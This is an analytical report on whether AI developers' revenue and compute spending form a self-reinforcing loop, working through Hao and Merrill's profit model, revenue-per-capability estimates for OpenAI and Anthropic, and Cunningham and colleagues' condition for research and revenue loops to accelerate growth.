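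Checking whether compute or revenue rose first could mislead, because Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Capacity that opens today therefore reflects revenue expected more than a year ago. A better test would be whether revenue beats its forecast after capacity arrives early and misses it after capacity arrives late. OpenAI must have the records for this, since Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, but the company hasn't published them.

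A rougher test may come by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about $10.5 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and it forecasts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. At the same ratio, 12 gigawatts would correspond to $126 billion of annualized revenue. If OpenAI gets the capacity and revenue falls far short, its earlier graph mostly reflected how it paid for compute. If revenue matches, the test will be inconclusive, because OpenAI may have built only as much as it expected to sell.

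## Hao and Merrill's profit-maximising developer

Altman and Ord disagree about how much more a developer earns from a better model, and neither describes the customers. Hao and Merrill do, in a model that combines scaling laws with a theory of demand to find how much a developer should spend on training to maximise profit. They conclude that spending can keep growing exponentially as long as chips and algorithms improve, but that it has grown faster than most versions of their model can justify. Their calibration has problems that bias the results in different directions, but correcting them mostly strengthens the conclusion. Even the most favourable version is a loop with ε of only about 0.3.

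### What the firm chooses

The firm has a monopoly. It chooses how many parameters n its model has, how many tokens of text d it trains on, and how many tokens t it sells to customers. Its profit is

π = t × (ωf(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt)/E

I use Hao and Merrill's notation here, so some letters have new meanings. The first bracket is the price of a token, where q is the model's quality, ωf(q) is the highest price at which a token could sell, and δ is how much the price must fall for each extra token sold. Training takes 6nd operations, serving takes 2nt, and a dollar buys E operations. Training data cost nothing.

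Suppose the highest price is $10, each token costs $2 to serve, and the price falls by $1 for each token sold. The firm does best by selling four tokens at $6 each. It earns $24, pays $8 for serving and has $16 left to cover training. Selling three or five tokens would leave $15.

Quality depends on size and data:

q = min{an^α, bd^β}

where a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data. Quality roughly corresponds to the inverse of the loss that further training could still remove. Hao and Merrill set both exponents to about 0.3, so doubling both size and data raises quality by 23 per cent. Doubling only one of them achieves nothing, because the other holds quality back. This is stricter than the law Hoffmann and colleagues found, under which a larger model trained on the same text still improves somewhat. It simplifies the problem, since the firm never gains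 from letting either input run ahead of the other.

### How buyers value quality

Each potential buyer pays for the model only if its quality reaches that buyer's threshold. The number of buyers therefore depends on how the thresholds are distributed, which a parameter γ describes. At γ = −1, each extra unit of quality adds the same number of buyers, while at γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number. When γ is positive, most buyers have low thresholds and the market eventually runs out of new buyers.

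Hao and Merrill assume that the highest price is proportional to the number of buyers whose thresholds the model meets. This gives f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ, or ln(q) when γ is zero:

| Quality | f(q), γ = −1 | f(q), γ = 0 | f(q), γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 15 | 2.77 | 0.94 |

Hao and Merrill allow nothing steeper than the γ = −1 column because they think returns to quality should diminish or at best stay constant. They treat γ = 0 as a reasonable default but acknowledge significant uncertainty.

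In this setup, a better model raises both the price the firm charges and the number of tokens it sells. If serving is free, doubling the highest price any buyer will pay from $10 to $20 leads the firm to sell ten tokens at $10 instead of five at $5, so revenue rises from $25 to $100. Revenue is proportional to the square of f(q). This favours the developer, because the revenue of a firm that gained buyers but could not raise its price would grow only in proportion to f(q).

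### When compute or data is the limit

Hao and Merrill can't solve for the best training budget exactly, so they derive upper limits on how fast it grows as technology improves. If data are plentiful and γ isn't zero, the budget C* in dollars grows no faster than

a^(−2γ/(1+αγ)) × (E/ρ)^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ))

where ρ is the number of training tokens per parameter. At γ = 0 the limit is a²E/ρ. With α at 0.3, a one per cent rise in the computation a dollar buys raises the limit by 1.86 per cent at γ = −1, by 1 per cent at γ = 0 and by 0.54 per cent at γ = 1. Cheaper chips can raise the total bill because they make a larger model worth training.

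The result reverses if data run short. Once the firm has used all D available tokens, extra parameters bring no benefit, so the amount of text determines the size of the model. Training then costs 6nD/E, which rises roughly with the square of D and falls as chips improve. If the stock of text and the algorithms stayed the same, a 1.37-fold annual improvement in hardware would cut the profit-maximising training budget by 27 per cent a year, because the firm would buy the same computation for less money. Usable text would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five) to make fivefold yearly growth in training compute worthwhile.

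Methods that extract more from each token also help, because the same text then supports a larger model. Extracting more from each parameter has the opposite effect, because a smaller model can then use up the text. This analysis probably understates the prospects of a firm short of data, because a larger model would still bring it some benefit under Hoffmann and colleagues' law.

### The comparison with actual growth

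For the case of plentiful data, Hao and Merrill use the growth rates introduced earlier (1.37-fold a year for hardware, threefold for algorithms and fivefold for training compute). At γ = −1, they report that the limit on budget growth is 7.59-fold a year, which is above the observed fivefold growth. At γ = 0, the limit is 4.11, so the observed growth is too fast to be profit-maximising. The limit equals 5 when γ is about −0.77, where demand is slightly less than proportional to quality.

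Hao and Merrill also consider a halt in hardware progress, which the researcher Tim Dettmers expects for physical reasons. Without that progress, the limits fall to 4.66 at γ = −1 and 3 at γ = 0, both below 5. Exponential growth could continue, as Altman's essay predicts, but more slowly than it has so far.

Hao and Merrill's two figures for γ = −1 don't match their formula, which gives 8.62 instead of 7.59 and 4.80 instead of 4.66 when α is 0.3. Neither correction changes whether the figure is above or below 5.

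### The loop strength inside the model

The same equations give the loop strength if serving costs are small enough to ignore. The arithmetic from here to the end of the section is this report's own, except where it repeats a published figure. In the most favourable case, γ = −1, a firm with ten times the training compute makes its model and its training text each 3.16 times as large. Quality rises by a factor of 3.16^0.3, or 1.41. The price and the number of tokens sold each rise by about the same factor, so revenue doubles. Doubling revenue with ten times the compute gives an ε of 0.30, which equals α.

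For γ between −1 and 0, ε is −αγ once quality is high, so it is 0.15 at γ = −0.5. At γ = 0, the highest price is proportional to the logarithm of quality and therefore rises with the logarithm of compute. Revenue is then the square of a logarithm, so ε falls to zero as the firm grows. When γ is positive, revenue approaches a ceiling.

At γ = −1, the published estimates of the scaling exponents that Hao and Merrill list imply an ε between about 0.20 and 0.36. This range depends heavily on measuring quality by the part of the loss that training can remove. If quality rose only as the 0.05 power of compute, as accuracy does in Ord's calculation, ε would be 0.1 for the same customers.

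All these loops are self-limiting. Without better chips or algorithms, the most profitable budget is a fixed sum, and a firm that reached it would have no reason to spend more. Every exponential trend in the paper comes from progress outside the loop.

### Dollars and operations

The observed fivefold growth is in the number of operations in a training run, whereas C* is measured in dollars. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, fivefold growth in operations requires 3.65-fold growth in spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), an updated version of the page the growth rates came from, gives a similar figure of 3.5-fold a year for training costs.

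Replacing 5 with 3.65 makes recent spending easier to justify. The break-even γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.62, and observed growth is now below the γ = 0 limit of 4.11. A longer record would make the spending even easier to justify. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). That rate would move the break-even γ to about −0.39.

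The comparison also changes if hardware stalls and a dollar stops buying more computation each year. A firm that wanted to keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year would then have to increase its spending fivefold a year as well, so 5 is the number to compare with the limits. For a firm that only kept its spending growing at the present rate, the number is 3.65, which is below the limit of 4.66 at γ = −1 but above the limit of 3 at γ = 0.

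### Efficiency entered as quality

A second problem has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. Threefold algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same quality with a third of the compute. Hao and Merrill represent this by multiplying both a and b by the square root of three each year. But a and b multiply quality, which responds weakly to compute, so they assume far more progress than Epoch AI measured.

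With a third of the compute, the model and its training text would each shrink by a factor of 1.73, and quality would fall by 15 per cent. Raising a and b by only 18 per cent would make up for this. Hao and Merrill raise them by 73 per cent, which cuts the compute needed for a given quality by a factor of 39.

With the smaller increase, the limit drops from 8.62 to 2.87 at γ = −1 and from 4.11 to 1.90 at γ = 0. Even the most permissive version of the model then rules out 3.65-fold growth in spending, and no γ in the permitted range reaches break-even.

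### Limits that are too loose

The theorems give upper limits on budget growth, which Hao and Merrill say further work could tighten. A budget that grows faster than the limit can't stay profit-maximising for long, but growth below the limit may still be too fast to maximise profit. The break-even γ is therefore the value at which the theorems can no longer rule out the observed growth. It doesn't show that a firm facing such customers would choose to grow that quickly.

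A jump at γ = 0 is one sign that the bounds are loose. As γ approaches zero from either side, the demand curve turns smoothly into a logarithm, and the bound from the first formula, with Hao and Merrill's inputs, approaches 1.37. At exactly zero, the second formula gives a bound of 4.11. The firm's best choice can't jump in this way, so at least the second bound must be far too high.

When serving costs are negligible, the most profitable budget can be solved for directly. At γ = −1, it is a fraction α of revenue and grows as outside progress to the power 0.43. If outside progress is 4.11-fold a year, the budget grows 1.83-fold a year, the same rate as for a reinvesting firm with ε = 0.3. At γ = 0, the best budget is proportional to the logarithm of quality. It rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

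| Yearly growth in best training budget | γ = −1 | γ = 0 | γ = −1, hardware stalled | γ = 0, hardware stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as published | 7.59 | 4.11 | 4.66 | 3.00 |
| Limit with efficiency corrected | 2.87 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.39 |
| Direct solution, efficiency corrected | 1.83 | falls towards 1 | 1.60 | falls towards 1 |

Ignoring serving costs makes little difference here. In the direct solution at γ = −1, with hardware still improving, the cost of serving a token rises by about 16 per cent a year because the model gets larger. The price rises by about 35 per cent a year, so serving costs take a shrinking share of revenue.

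The result also holds when the inputs change. With Epoch AI's newer estimate that hardware improves 1.49-fold a year, the best budget grows 1.9-fold. Across the range of published scaling exponents, it grows between 1.4-fold and 2.2-fold. Tenfold algorithmic progress, the highest estimate considered earlier, would raise growth to about 3.1-fold, still below 3.65-fold.

A loose limit can also be misleading about what raises spending. Because their limit falls when the firm gets more from each parameter, Hao and Merrill conclude that the best training budget falls too. In the direct solution at γ = −1, the model gets smaller, but the firm trains it on enough extra text that total spending rises. Better use of parameters and better use of data raise spending equally.

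Hao and Merrill's proof of the first limit works only for positive γ, because one of its terms changes sign when γ is negative. The proof therefore doesn't cover γ = −1 or γ = −0.77. The limit probably still holds, because the direct solution grows more slowly than the limit whenever hardware improves.

### The most profitable budget and the largest affordable one

The loop in the earlier sections describes what a firm can afford if it puts its revenue back into compute. Hao and Merrill describe what its owners would choose if they wanted the largest profit. With ε at 0.3, the two budgets are far apart. In the following example, serving is free and the firm could just afford a training budget of 100:

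| Training budget | Revenue | Profit | Revenue from last dollar of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | $1.50 |
| 18 | 60 | 42 | $1.00 |
| 50 | 81 | 31 | $0.49 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | $0.30 |

Profit is highest when the last dollar spent on training brings in one dollar of revenue. In general, this happens when the training budget is a fraction ε of revenue. A firm that reinvests all its revenue spends more than five times as much on training as the profit-maximising firm, and its last dollar brings in only 30 cents.

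Both firms grow at the same rate because each spends a constant share of its revenue. Prioritising growth over profit therefore makes a firm larger but does not make it grow faster in the long run. If ε were above one, the profit-maximising firm would have no optimal budget. Once it was large enough to make a profit, each further dollar spent would bring in more than a dollar, so it would spend whatever it could raise.

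Growth rates alone can't show that developers spend too much, since a firm that starts far below its most profitable budget can grow faster than 1.83-fold a year while it catches up. If its spending grows 3.65-fold a year, the ratio of the most profitable budget to its actual budget roughly halves each year. A firm that began at a thousandth of its most profitable budget would need about ten years to reach it. It could then keep up that pace for about two and a half more years by moving to full reinvestment, and for longer with money from investors.

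Anthropic's accounts show how far a real firm can be from either rule. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, its research compute in the first half of 2025 cost at least eight times the revenue left after serving customers. A firm maximising its profit for that half-year would have spent much less. A year later, research compute cost about 43 per cent of the revenue left after serving customers. If Anthropic had chosen that amount to maximise current profit, its ε would be about 0.43, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it did. It was buying compute for models that would earn money later.

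The profit function covers a single period, so it gives no value to later earnings. It also leaves out competition and therefore any need to spend to keep up with rivals.

In Hao and Merrill's model, demand also grows only because AI models improve. In practice, people may start using AI because colleagues do or because their software now includes it. If such reasons raised revenue from a model of unchanged quality by 62 per cent a year, and ε were still 0.3, the most profitable training budget would grow 3.65-fold a year, as fast as actual spending. This is close to Ord's explanation of OpenAI's record, in which revenue grows for other reasons and pays for the compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows total compute spending, including serving, growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which is compatible with either fast-growing demand or overspending.

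### Demand steeper than linear

Hao and Merrill exclude values of γ below −1, at which each extra unit of quality would bring in more buyers than the last. Their reasons are the law of diminishing returns and the view of AI as a "normal technology". They accept that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose such a value. They also leave out the possibility that better models speed up progress in chips and algorithms.

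The excluded range contains the value that would fit the record. Without other sources of demand growth, 3.65-fold growth in spending would maximise profit only if ε were about 0.48 and γ about −1.6. The highest price would then rise as the 1.6 power of quality, so doubling quality would roughly triple that price.

Such a loop would still be self-limiting. ε would reach one only if γ were about −3.3, where the exponents in the first theorem become infinite. Doubling quality would then raise the highest price tenfold. Demand could therefore be much steeper than Hao and Merrill allow without making the loop accelerate.

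It is also hard to defend −1 as a natural boundary, because γ depends on how one measures quality. If the score were the square of the one Hao and Merrill use, α would be 0.6 instead of 0.3, and customers with a γ of −1.6 would have a γ of −0.8. The same customers, paying the same prices, would then fall within the permitted range, and their ε would still be 0.48 because the two changes cancel. Diminishing returns to quality is a reasonable assumption only for a scale on which equal steps mean something to buyers, and the inverse of a prediction error is not obviously such a scale.

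## Estimating the loop's strength from capability scores and revenue

Hao and Merrill's ε of about 0.3 depends on assumptions about what customers will pay. Another approach is to estimate ε from data, by measuring how many index points extra compute adds and how much revenue rises with each point. The simplest version gives almost exactly one. Most corrections lower that figure, and the estimates range from about 0.3 to slightly above one. All annualized and quarterly revenue figures below are unaudited, and calculations that combine sources are this report's own.

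### From compute to capability

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the first link, from training compute to capability, has a slope of about 6.5. They fit a straight line to Epoch AI's data on many models, plotting ECI score against the natural logarithm of training compute. At this slope, doubling compute adds 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15 (6.5 × ln 10). They treat the slope as roughly constant because the relationship has looked close to log-linear over many orders of magnitude.

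Later models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of a line through models of different dates includes some of the gains from algorithms. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing models that share a training recipe. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found an average slope of 0.168 on the raw scale behind the index. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, and the two are 20 points apart on the index. One raw unit therefore equals about 24 index points, which makes the average slope about 4.0, or 9 points per tenfold rise in compute. The slopes for the three families range from 2.9 to 4.8.

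That evidence is inconclusive because the sample is small and old, and Epoch AI has since updated its scores. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 15.2 points more than the 7-billion version. If both were trained on the same text, that is about 15 points for a tenfold rise in compute, which agrees with the slope of 6.5. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 51 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 13.6 points more, which is only 8 points per tenfold rise. The uncertainty is large because the 90 per cent intervals for the two Llama 2 scores are each more than 11 points wide.

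The best score on the index rises by 14 points a year, which provides another check on the slope. At a slope of 6.5, four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute accounts for 9 to 10.5 of those points. The rest implies that algorithms become only 1.7 to 2.2 times as efficient each year. The more common estimate of threefold progress implies a slope of 5.2 to 5.6. A slope of 4.0 would require six- to ninefold progress a year, which is close to the highest published estimates. Because a lower slope implies faster algorithmic progress, a slope of 6.5 is inconsistent with tenfold progress.

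### From capability to revenue

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated the second link in August 2026. It used revenue as one of three measures to predict when AI would replace human programmers at a leading AI company. The group fitted an exponential curve to the leading model developer's annualized revenue as a function of the ECI, and found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points, or about 17 per cent per point.

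Multiplying the two links gives ε. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold rise in compute adds 15 points, and 15 points raise revenue tenfold, so ε is 1.00 (6.5 × ln 10/15). It is a coincidence that the result is so close to 1, since a slope of 6 would give 0.92 and a slope of 7 would give 1.07. The slope of 4.0 from the Llama families gives 0.61.

The forecasters warn that their fit ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as changes in the share of compute that serves customers and in the profit margin on serving. They add that revenue might not be an exponential function of the index even if both stayed constant. They use judgement to allow for these limitations. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the current rate.

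Their model assumes that the index rises 15 points a year and is linear in the logarithm of effective compute. At a slope of 6.5, effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and ε is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly revenue factor:

| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue gain per ECI point | ε at slope 6.5 | ε at slope 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8% | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 5-fold | 11% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
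| 7-fold | 14% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold | 17% | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The expected slowdown alone lowers ε from 1.00 to between 0.70 and 0.84. If the index rises by 14 points a year instead of 15, every estimate in the table increases by about 7 per cent, and tenfold revenue growth implies an ε of 1.07. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether a firm growing as fast as Anthropic has an ε above or below one.

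### Which revenue growth to use

The two largest developers are at opposite ends of that table. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was about $17 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), which relays a post on X, reports that Anthropic's revenue was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier.

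Comparing each firm's revenue with the score of its own best model gives the following estimates, again at a slope of 6.5. For the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue is multiplied by four:

| Firm and period | Rise in best ECI score | Revenue factor | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2024 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
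| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 1.23 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1.05 |

OpenAI needed 29 points, not 15, to raise its revenue tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's figure matches Anthropic's record much better than OpenAI's. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic raises one firm's apparent ε and lowers the other's, even if neither model has changed. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was higher.

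Adding the two firms together removes this effect. Their combined revenue rose about 5.5-fold, from about $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion a year later. With the index rising 14 points a year, that implies an ε of 0.79. Adding 40 per cent to OpenAI's revenue in both years, to allow for the firms' different treatment of cloud sales, lowers the growth to 4.9-fold and ε to 0.74. The two firms could still have taken customers from Google and others, so the combined figure is probably a little too high for the industry.

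Even after its slowdown, Anthropic grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, a pace of almost fivefold a year. Its annualized revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to the company's filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). But the company also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

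OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At 14 points a year, the index gains about 2.3 points in two months. If every 15 points raised revenue tenfold, OpenAI's revenue should have grown by about 43 per cent. Even with an ε of 0.48, it would have grown by about 19 per cent. Two months is a short time, and rounding may hide some growth, but the fitted relationship clearly doesn't hold from month to month.

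Anthropic's plans also imply slower growth. PYMNTS reports a 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion. If October's pace holds for the whole fourth quarter, 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, and it would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach the target. If the index kept rising 15 points a year, ε would be only 0.28. Companies often set targets they expect to beat, so this estimate is better read as a cautious case than a forecast.

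### What else raises revenue

These estimates all attribute revenue growth entirely to better models and none to wider adoption. If revenue from an unchanged model would have doubled in a year, better models account for only half of the growth factor. At 15 points a year and a slope of 6.5, that lowers every estimate by 0.30, so 0.48 falls to 0.18 and 1.00 to 0.70.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post made a similar objection, arguing that much AI revenue in 2026 comes from companies' pilot projects and from compute deals that suppliers finance, so revenue could keep rising while capability stood still. Advertising is one source of revenue that doesn't need a better model. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August advertising revenue was heading for $1 billion a year, according to the Russian-language *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*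 (2026). That is about 2 per cent of the company's annualized revenue.

OpenAI's third quarter suggests that wider adoption also explains only part of the growth in revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that revenue rose by almost half, while the number of paying ChatGPT customers rose only slightly, to about 100 million. New subscribers therefore can't account for most of the growth. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits demand for newer models and for business products. Some business customers were presumably new, but they may have come because the models had improved, in which case their spending belongs in ε.

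Delays between a model's release and its sales can bias the estimate in either direction. A constant delay causes no bias while the index rises steadily, because each year's gain is the same, but it does when the pace changes. OpenAI's growth in 2025 implies an ε of 0.63 when compared with that year's rise in its best score, and 0.48 when compared with the larger rise of 2024. Business customers may also need years to reorganize their work around a new model. In that case, their first-year spending understates what the model will eventually earn, and the true ε is higher than a short record suggests.

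Inference compute affects both links. On the revenue side, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, down from $2.08 in the second, according to Tom's Hardware. Its spending on compute rose by nearly 80 per cent in one quarter, while revenue rose by less than 50 per cent. Some of the extra revenue probably came from having more chips to serve customers, since chips that arrive in one quarter can do little to improve the models on sale in that quarter.

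More inference also raises test scores. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. If training compute did not produce all of those 14 points, the slope on training compute is lower than the growth of the index suggests. If the earlier models' training compute grew at least fourfold a year, their rise of 6 points a year implies a slope of at most 4.3, even if their algorithms did not improve. But the training compute of the record-setting models of that period may have grown more slowly than the general trend, which would allow a higher slope.

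Together, these corrections can be large. The two firms' joint growth gives an ε of 0.79. If half of the growth factor came from wider adoption, ε falls to 0.47, and with the slope from the Llama families it falls to 0.29. An ε near one requires both the steeper slope and the assumption that capability explains nearly all of Anthropic's growth. An ε between 0.3 and 0.8 fits the evidence better, though the long-run value could be higher because adoption is slow.

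### Comparison with spending

At an ε of 0.48, the value for threefold revenue growth, the steady-growth formula gives training budgets that grow about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.57-fold growth in investment that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculated. Other estimates are mostly lower. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and dividing that by 1.37-fold hardware progress gives spending growth of 2.9- to 3.65-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which implies that spending grows about 2.4-fold. OpenAI's revenue and losses imply that its operating costs rose by about 24 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which is also about 2.4-fold at a yearly rate.

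The close match with 3.57 is weak evidence for the loop, because revenue did not set these budgets. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of the developers' spending on the basis of expectations. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, so its budgets could have grown 3.6-fold a year at almost any ε, as long as investors were willing to fund them. Anthropic has also already fixed much of its future spending. EconoTimes reports that the company has committed $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That $451.6 billion averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's annualized revenue in October.

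Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much extra budget a better model brings in, whether from customers or from investors. This would describe the present loop more accurately but give a different quantity from ε. Investors lend or invest against revenue they expect later, so a budget elasticity above one could last only until they wanted their money back. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that nobody has published credible estimates of how financing costs respond to capability.

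The inputs to the match are also inconsistent. The ε of 0.48 is calculated from revenue that triples each year, but the formula then has revenue growing 3.6-fold, the same as budgets. Effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year and the index would rise by 17.6 points, more than the 15 assumed at the start. If outside progress is 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.11-fold, revenue, budgets and the index all grow at the assumed rates, but the result no longer matches the 3.57-fold growth in spending.

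Higher values of ε fit observed spending much worse. If revenue grew fivefold a year and budgets followed, effective compute would grow about 20-fold a year. With ε at 0.70, that would raise revenue growth to about eightfold a year, and budgets would speed up again, until revenue and budgets were both growing 27-fold a year. Nothing like this has happened, so either ε is lower than 0.70 or developers have not been able to turn revenue into training compute that quickly. Long waits for chips and data centres make the second explanation plausible, at least for now.

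### The straight line since September 2024

If developers could reinvest without delay, the strength of the loop would also affect how fast the index rises. Using the same slope and the same rate of outside progress as above, the formula implies these steady rates:

| ε | Effective compute, yearly factor | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 0.48 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.70 | 109 | 30 |

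The observed rate is 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini at 137 to Claude Fable 5 at 162. If the line continues, a model that sets a record at the end of 2026 should score about 170, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 166 to 176.

The closeness of 13 to 14 does not establish that ε is 0.3. A loop in steady growth produces a straight line at any ε below one. Budget increases by the same factor every year also produce one, even if better models earn investors nothing extra. The rate in the table also depends on outside progress, so slower algorithmic progress combined with a stronger loop could give the same 14 points.

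The line is better evidence about changes in pace. It would bend upwards if progress accelerated strongly and downwards if growth weakened rapidly. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method detects an acceleration by simulating data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also found accelerations in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. On real data, it found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared.

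Another doubling since then would probably be visible by now. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed, because the index is logarithmic. If yearly growth in training spending rose from 3.5-fold to 4.5-fold, the index would gain only 1.6 extra points a year at a slope of 6.5. Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record is about 6 points wide even in the middle of the period it covers, so a change of this size would take several years to stand out. The scores since September 2024 are therefore evidence against a loop that has already begun to accelerate strongly, but they are consistent with steady growth, a slow acceleration or a slow decline.

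The frontier also combines models from different firms, while each firm has to fund its own loop. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Yet Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when its best model scored 155.0 and OpenAI's scored 158.6. One possible explanation is Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. If customers were paying mainly for coding, the rise in Anthropic's general score understates the improvement they paid for. Anthropic's ε of more than one could then come partly from measuring the wrong capability, which is another reason to give more weight to the two firms' combined figure.

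## Cunningham and colleagues on several feedback loops at once

The calculations so far treat most algorithmic progress as coming from outside the revenue loop. But AI models now help write and test the algorithms behind their successors, which creates a second loop through research. A revenue loop with ε near 0.5 slows down on its own, but it could accelerate when combined with a strong enough research loop. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for this, though they put numbers only on the research loop.

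### The research loop

In their model, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms further. The strength of this loop, like ε, is a product of elasticities. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.5 per cent improvement through the research that better models do, the strength is 0.5.

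"Eventually" matters because each discovery affects how quickly the next ones arrive, an effect which φ measures in Jones's growth model. If more capable models raise the flow of improvements by 0.25 per cent and φ is 0.5, algorithms end up 0.25/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5 per cent, better than they would have been.

Cunningham and colleagues call growth "self-sustaining acceleration" when it speeds up even though outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay constant. This requires the feedback loops to have a total strength above one. Fully automating research isn't enough, because ideas may become harder to find faster than better models can make up for it.

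### The condition with revenue

With revenue included, the condition has three terms:

αθ/(1 − φ) + η(τ + d) + αη(e + i)/(1 − φ) > 1

All the letters are elasticities. Capability responds to algorithms (α), training compute (τ) and data (d). Revenue responds to capability (η). The flow of algorithmic improvements responds to capability (θ), to compute for experiments (e) and to inference compute used to run AI models as researchers (i).

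| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| αθ/(1 − φ) | Better models do more research, which improves the next models |
| η(τ + d) | Better models earn more revenue, which buys training compute and data |
| αη(e + i)/(1 − φ) | Better models earn more revenue, which buys compute for research |

The first term is the research loop, which needs no extra money. The second contains this report's loop strength, since ε is η × τ. The third is new here and could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

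### Why the loops add up

Two accumulating quantities are enough to show why the terms add up. Let A be the efficiency of the firm's algorithms and T its stock of training compute, so effective compute is A × T. Without wear or outside progress,

dT/dt = k(AT)^ε

dA/dt = cA^φ(AT)^u

where k and c are constants, and u is the percentage rise in the flow of algorithmic improvements when effective compute rises by 1 per cent.

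If T grows at a constant rate g_T, purchases must grow at the same rate as the stock, so g_T = ε(g_A + g_T). In the same way, constant growth in algorithms requires g_A = φg_A + u(g_A + g_T). This gives g_A = r(g_A + g_T), where r = u/(1 − φ) is the strength of the research loop. Adding the two results gives

g_A + g_T = (r + ε)(g_A + g_T)

Steady growth is therefore possible only if r + ε is exactly one. If the sum is lower, purchases and discoveries shrink relative to the stocks they add to, and growth fades. A higher sum has the opposite effect, and growth accelerates.

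In the following invented example, φ is zero and each quantity that can grow starts at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year:

| Active loops | Total strength | Growth of effective compute at start | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only (r = 0.56) | 0.56 | 100% | 31% |
| Revenue only (ε = 0.48) | 0.48 | 100% | 28% |
| Both | 1.04 | 200% | 251% |
| Both, with r = 0.28 | 0.76 | 200% | 92% |

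Each loop fades on its own because a 1 per cent gain in effective compute leads to a further gain of only about half a per cent. Together, the loops produce a further gain of 1.04 per cent, so the gains grow with each round. Better algorithms raise revenue, which buys more compute, and the extra compute produces models that are better at research.

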